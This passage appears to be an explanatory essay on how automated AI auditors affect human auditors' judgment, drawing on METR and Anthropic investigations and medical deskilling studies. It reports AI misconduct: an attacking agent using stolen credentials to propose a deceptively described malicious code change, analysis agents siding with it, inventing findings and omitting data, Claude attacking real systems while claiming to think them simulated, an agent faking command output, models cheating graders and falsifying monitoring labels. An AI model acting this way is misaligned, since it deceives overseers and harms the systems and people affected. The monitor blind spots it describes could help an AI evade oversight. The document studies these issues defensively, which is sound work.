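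The researchers therefore had agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was hard to check because short excerpts made little sense out of context. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

The agents also tended to take the side of whatever agent they were reading about. In one transcript, an attacking agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-looking description. The analysis agent's account didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The researchers asked a second analysis agent, but it was no help because it leaned the same way. It suggested that the first might have made the behavior sound too worrying, since other agents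 had approved the change.

METR believes a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that the investigation would have been impossible without AI in the time available. This is the researchers' own assessment rather than a measured comparison, though the errors they caught support it.

People and automated monitors can also be misled by the same claim from a model. Anthropic first concluded that Claude had attacked real systems during tests because Claude believed they were simulated, as its written reasoning often claimed. After rerunning parts of the incidents with altered evidence, the company decided that this reasoning was biased and that it had relied too much on what Claude said it believed. One of the company's new automated monitors would have missed the most serious incident because it accepted Claude's claim that nothing was real.

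An AI search can also miss cases that are outside the transcripts it covers. Anthropic's first search, which covered about 141,000 transcripts, missed a set from runs that also had internet access. The company found the set weeks later while gathering material for METR, and it contained a fourth incident.

### What people stop practicing

Auditors use their time more productively when they read selected transcripts. But they also see many more failures and far fewer ordinary sessions, so they may never gain the sense of normal behavior that probably helped Bowman.

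Seeing the score first also interferes with practice. An auditor who reads "9 out of 10 for deception" at the top of a transcript mostly looks for reasons to accept that verdict instead of forming their own. If the score is wrong, the auditor may learn to make the same mistake as the grader.

No published study seems to have measured whether auditors lose skill this way. Indirect evidence comes from medicine, where researchers have studied how clinicians respond to bad advice from an AI and how they perform after the AI is switched off.

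In a 2023 study, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every experience level chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct only about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 45%. Experience helped, but even experts often followed bad advice. The suggestions were wrong more often than a good AI's would be, so the experiment shows how much people defer, not how often patients would be harmed.

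### Doctors after the AI is switched off

During a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel and looks for growths that could become cancer, such as adenomas. Software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. A common measure of a doctor's skill is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that had introduced such software. They compared only examinations done without the software, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 afterward, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of lost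 skill.

That drop is worrying, but the study wasn't randomized. The mix of patients may have changed, for instance if doctors began using the software more for some kinds of patient than others. Season or a general trend could also have contributed, and three months is a short period.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed the same doctors before, during and after a period with the software. The trial used a somewhat different measure, counting examinations that found a growth of at least 5 millimeters.

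| Doctors | Before | With AI | Afterward, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | not compared | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced Norwegian doctors showed no significant loss, but their results don't rule out a fall of about five points, so a real loss of two to five points would be consistent with both studies. The Norwegians used the software for a limited block of examinations, about 100 to 300 for most of them, whereas in Poland it had become part of routine work.

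The inexperienced doctors found more growths while the software was on. Pedersen and colleagues had expected this gain to last, but after they adjusted for differences between patients, almost none of it remained once the software was off. Some of these doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the final phase, so a small lasting gain could have gone unnoticed. Still, the trial provides no evidence that working with a good detector teaches people to detect, which should concern anyone who plans to train junior auditors by having them work alongside an automated one.

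Automated help can have drawbacks even while it is in use. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* reports that AI consistently increased adenoma detection in trials, but doctors also removed 39% more hyperplastic polyps, which may mean unnecessary procedures. It finds no consensus on how doctors and AI should share the work.

All of this concerns a quick visual task in which the software marks a spot on a screen. An auditor has more time to disagree with the software, but is judging something much less definite than a growth.

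### Ways to protect judgment

The simplest safeguard is to hide the automated auditor's score until the human auditor has written down a verdict and a credence. Fogliato and colleagues tried this order in 2022 with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who gave a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. The method made them more independent but no better at telling good advice from bad. They took no longer, but they found the AI less useful.

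Hiding the score achieves little if the auditor knows that every transcript came from the top of the list. Mixing in randomly chosen transcripts solves this and shows auditors what ordinary behavior looks like. It also provides a rough check on the filter, but can miss rare failures. If an auditor reads 300 transcripts from the 100,000 that a filter discarded and finds nothing, as many as 1,000 unsafe ones could remain. Nobody seems to have tested whether reading random samples preserves auditors' skill.

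METR's investigation included two checks of this kind. The researchers tried to trace 100 random messages between agents to transcripts in their collection, and found that the collection covered nearly all the relevant agents. They also used an AI to search for transcripts in which an agent had faked a command's output. The search found 96 but missed at least one agent already known to have done this, so they treated 96 as a minimum. Testing a filter on known cases takes minutes and can expose blind spots that reading its results would not.

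Periodic tests without AI are the third safeguard, and evidence from medicine supports them indirectly. In the elbow X-ray trial, trainees who read 20 test cases every two months kept their skill for a year, but they had no AI to use between tests. Such tests would detect a decline across a team of auditors better than a decline in one auditor. If an auditor normally catches 70% of unsafe transcripts, a test containing 20 of them would measure that rate with a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, far larger than the drop in Poland. A company could pool its auditors' results, or collect more results by planting failures in the normal queue.

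### If the machine becomes the better judge

One could object that all this effort protects a skill that is losing its value. Nobody practices multiplying large numbers by hand for the sake of accuracy, and if automated auditors become more accurate than people, a person who overrules them will usually make the judgment worse.

The blogger peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, skimmed runs that an automated grader had flagged as cheating by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The model's explanations seemed so reasonable that the grader at first looked faulty. A closer look showed that the grader was right, because the model's output misstated the numbers used in its code.

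*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes an AI system that looks for errors in tests for AI agents. In one test, the official solution dropped two samples that the instructions never mentioned. All five AI models in the study noticed this, but the human experts had not. Because the researchers scored the system by its agreement with the experts' corrections, the finding counted against it. Agreement with people alone cannot show that an automated auditor has become better than they are at finding errors.

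AI tools can also use evidence that isn't available to a person reading transcripts. The blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how the company audited Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading Claude's internal activity reviewed each transcript, and a judge model concluded that awareness of being tested had affected something Claude did in 43% of them. A model can have that awareness without writing it down, so a person can't confirm the figure by reading the transcripts. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists an April 2026 experiment in which AI agents did better than human researchers at training a strong model with only a weaker one to supervise it. The experiment involved research rather than auditing, but it makes it less likely that humans will always have better judgment than AI.

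This evidence comes from single cases and related tasks. Nobody seems to have rerun the saboteur game with a newer automated auditor working alone, which would be the most direct test of whether Bowman's contribution is still needed.

Even if the objection is right, people would still have to check the automated auditor, and their checks can be useful even if the auditor has better judgment. Suppose an automated auditor judges 95% of models correctly and a person 80%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They disagree on 23% of models. The auditor is right in most of these disagreements, so the person shouldn't simply overrule it. But the disagreements include four fifths of the auditor's errors, and the team can investigate those models further.

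| The person | Disagreements | Disagreements in which the machine is wrong | Machine's errors that the person exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 80% of the time | 23% of models | 17% | 80% |
| Right 60% of the time | 41% of models | 7% | 60% |
| Copies the machine | none | none | none |

As people lose skill, checking therefore takes more work and catches fewer errors, and once they adopt the machine's verdicts it catches none. *DeepFact* (2026) found that when one AI agent reviewed another's verdicts on factual claims, the result was more accurate than the reviewed agent alone, even if the reviewer was the weaker of the two.

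A second AI is cheaper than a human checker and can read everything, and for many purposes it will probably be enough. But this depends on the two AIs making unrelated mistakes, and METR's two analysis agents, which ran the same model, made related ones. The *Alignment Science Blog* also lists a July 2026 case study in which frontier models falsified labels meant for AI monitoring. A human auditor who is less accurate than either AI but makes different mistakes could catch an error that both AIs share.
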